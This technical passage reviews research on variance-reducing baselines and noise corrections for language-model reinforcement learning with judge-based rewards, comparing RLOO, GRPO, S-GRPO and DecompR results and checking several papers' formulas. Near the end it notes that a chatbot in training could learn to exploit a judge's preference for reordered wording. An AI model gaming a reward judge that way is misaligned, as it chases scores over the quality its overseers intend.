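Zeng and colleagues first measured how shrinkage affects the baseline's accuracy. They took saved versions of a model from a training run on math problems and estimated each problem's mean reward from 128 answers. Compared with RLOO, shrinkage reduced the baseline's mean squared error by 39.4% with two answers per problem, 25.1% with four and 13.4% with eight.

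The gradient improved less. Its squared distance from a reference gradient, calculated from 256 answers per problem, fell by 12.5%, 8.6% and 5.7%. Reported reductions in gradient variance during training ranged from 11.2% to 67.1%, but these figures compare models that had already diverged from each other, so part of the difference may reflect what each model had learned.

The most informative training comparison used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, with five runs for each method:

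| Answers per problem | RLOO | Shrunken baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.5% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 8 | 58.3% | 58.9% |

Each gain is only 1.4 to 2.3 standard errors, judging by the spread between runs. But the gains average 0.8 points with a standard error of about 0.24, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The shrunken baseline also beat four other baselines at every number of answers tested.

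Some gains elsewhere were much larger. On logic puzzles about four people who either always lie or always tell the truth, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.9%. In the experiment closest to the shop's, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, scored the answers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. Llama's win rate rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on one version of Arena-Hard and from 5.6% to 7.4% on another. Zeng and colleagues give no error bars for any of these results.

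### Estimating how much to shrink the baseline

To calculate λ, the program has to estimate τ² and v from the batch. For τ², Zeng and colleagues use the variance of the observed message means. But those means contain noise, so their variance is about τ² + σ²/m, where σ² is the variance within a message. They also estimate v as σ²/m instead of σ²/(m − 1). In a large batch, their weight is therefore about

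(σ²/m) / (τ² + 2σ²/m)

The estimate of λ can't exceed one half. If all messages had the same mean reward, the theorem's λ would be close to 1, but the estimate would be close to 0.5.

In the shop's example with four replies, the estimated λ is 0.24 instead of 0.38, but it still achieves 87% of the possible reduction in the baseline's squared error. In large batches, the estimated λ is always at least half the correct value, so it achieves at least 75% of the possible reduction.

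A larger λ might not improve training anyway. On two kinds of puzzle, the program estimated λ at 0.43 and 0.41. Removing the sampling noise would raise both to roughly 0.8. When Zeng and colleagues tried a range of values for λ, about 0.4 gave the lowest gradient variance on each kind of puzzle and on a mixture of both. The theorem's λ minimises the baseline's squared error, which is not quite the same as minimising the gradient's variance. The gradient also depends on how strongly each answer's probability responds to a change in the parameters, and this can vary with the reward.

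Yu and colleagues use a similar baseline to train a small network that chooses how an image generator spaces its processing steps. They do subtract the sampling noise from the variance between prompts. But their formula for the variance within a prompt, as printed, uses each reward's distance from the mean of the other rewards. This is m/(m − 1) times its distance from the mean of all m rewards, so the formula overstates the variance by a factor of m²/(m − 1)².

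With four replies, the overstatement is a factor of 1.8, and the shop's λ would be 0.64, which gives only 54% of the possible reduction. With two replies, the number Yu and colleagues used, the factor is 4. The shop's estimate of τ² would then be zero, so the baseline would ignore the message's own scores.

Their method still beat RLOO in all 20 combinations of image generator and number of steps. The rewards came from HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. On the generator Flux-Dev, the average score rose from 26.48 to 29.21 with five steps, but only from 31.10 to 31.36 with 80 steps.

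The shop can avoid both errors by estimating σ² and τ² for its messages in the same way as for its instructions.

### Two opposite corrections for right-or-wrong rewards

El Mansouri and colleagues study rewards of 0 or 1 that sometimes flip at random. A wrong answer gets a 1 with probability ρ⁺, and a right answer gets a 0 with probability ρ⁻. They prove that these flips multiply Dr. GRPO's average gradient by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. In GRPO, the factor is the correlation between observed and true rewards, which corresponds to the shop's 0.82.

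One method corrects each reward r to (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻), the Rogan–Gladen formula for a single verdict, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the judge's false positive and false negative rates. In GRPO, this correction alone would cancel, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The method therefore divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation instead of the observed one, which restores the average gradient to the size it would have without judge errors.

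Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, do the opposite. Their method, S-GRPO, multiplies GRPO's advantages by the same correlation after the division, making them smaller still. The table shows the multipliers when both flip rates are 10%:

| True success rate on a problem | Correlation | El Mansouri and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
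|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 1.60 | 0.62 |

The multipliers differ because El Mansouri and colleagues want a gradient that is right on average, while Shen and colleagues minimise the squared error of each advantage, which is shrinkage. GRPO's division has already multiplied a true deviation by √w, so multiplying by √w again gives the full factor of w. A multiplier common to all problems matters little, since the step size can offset it. The important difference is that the unbiased correction gives more influence to problems with a low or high success rate, where the noise is worst, while S-GRPO gives them less. With an assumed flip rate of 15%, S-GRPO gives no weight to any group with one or seven correct answers out of eight.

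Both papers report improvements, but the evidence for each has weaknesses. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of flip rates for all problems, so their correction multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by the same constant. This is equivalent to using a larger step size and a weaker KL penalty, which could explain why Llama-3.2-1B surprisingly scored higher on GSM8K with the correction at flip rates of 10% and 20% (71.0%) than with no noise (65.7%). The paper suggests that the correction may also act as regularisation.

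They also trained with existing reward models, turning the scores into right-or-wrong verdicts. With GRPO and one of these reward models, accuracy was 76.5% without correction, 79.1% with the full correction, and 72.8% with the partial correction that should cancel exactly. The drop to 72.8% is most likely due to chance differences between training runs, and it is larger than the gain from the full correction.

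Shen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct final answers, and assumed that some correct answers come from faulty reasoning. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four mathematics tests was 56.0% with S-GRPO and 51.5% with GRPO. Each figure is an average over the best three of about 31 checkpoints, and choosing the best probably inflates both. When they deliberately flipped 20% of the rewards, GRPO made no meaningful progress in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO continued to improve.

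### Advantages with the wrong sign

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often judge noise makes GRPO push a reply in the wrong direction. If a reply's average score is d points from its group's mean and the judge's errors are independent and normal, the advantage has the correct sign with probability

Φ(d / (σ_ξ √(1 − 1/G)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ_ξ² is the variance of the judge's error, and G is the number of replies in the group. For the shop, with four replies and one judge call each, a reply one point from the mean gets the correct sign 95% of the time.

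Most replies are closer to the mean than that. If the replies' average scores are also normally distributed, about 20% of all replies get the wrong sign with one judge call and 11% with four. Shrinking the rewards doesn't change any signs. The errors do less damage than you might expect from these percentages, because they mostly affect replies near the mean, which have small advantages. Judge noise is also as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so its effect averages out over many updates.

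Judge bias doesn't average out in this way. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges at temperature zero on travel plans for groups of two to eight people. Each judge scored 60 plans five times unchanged, then scored up to 55 reworded versions of each. Among the better plans for eight travellers, scores varied more between rewordings (average variance 1.10) than between repeated scorings of the same text (0.42). Gemini 3 Flash always gave an unchanged plan the same score, but reordering the discussion of the travellers raised one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. A chatbot in training could learn to exploit such a preference.

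Zheng and colleagues are also the only group of the five to report training on scores from a prompted language-model judge. Their method, DecompR, scores each traveller's satisfaction separately, checks facts with software where possible, and combines the results with weights fixed in advance. After GRPO training with DecompR, the model's plans scored 7.07 for group utility, compared with 6.50 after training on a single overall judge score for each plan and 6.17 before training.

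The improvement may not have come from lower noise, because DecompR also changes what the reward measures. For the better plans for eight travellers, the variance between rewordings was 0.82 with a fixed rubric and 1.57 with a single overall score. Yet training on the rubric gave a slightly lower group utility, 6.31 instead of 6.50. A cleaner test would keep the judge and its prompt the same and change only the number of calls per reply.
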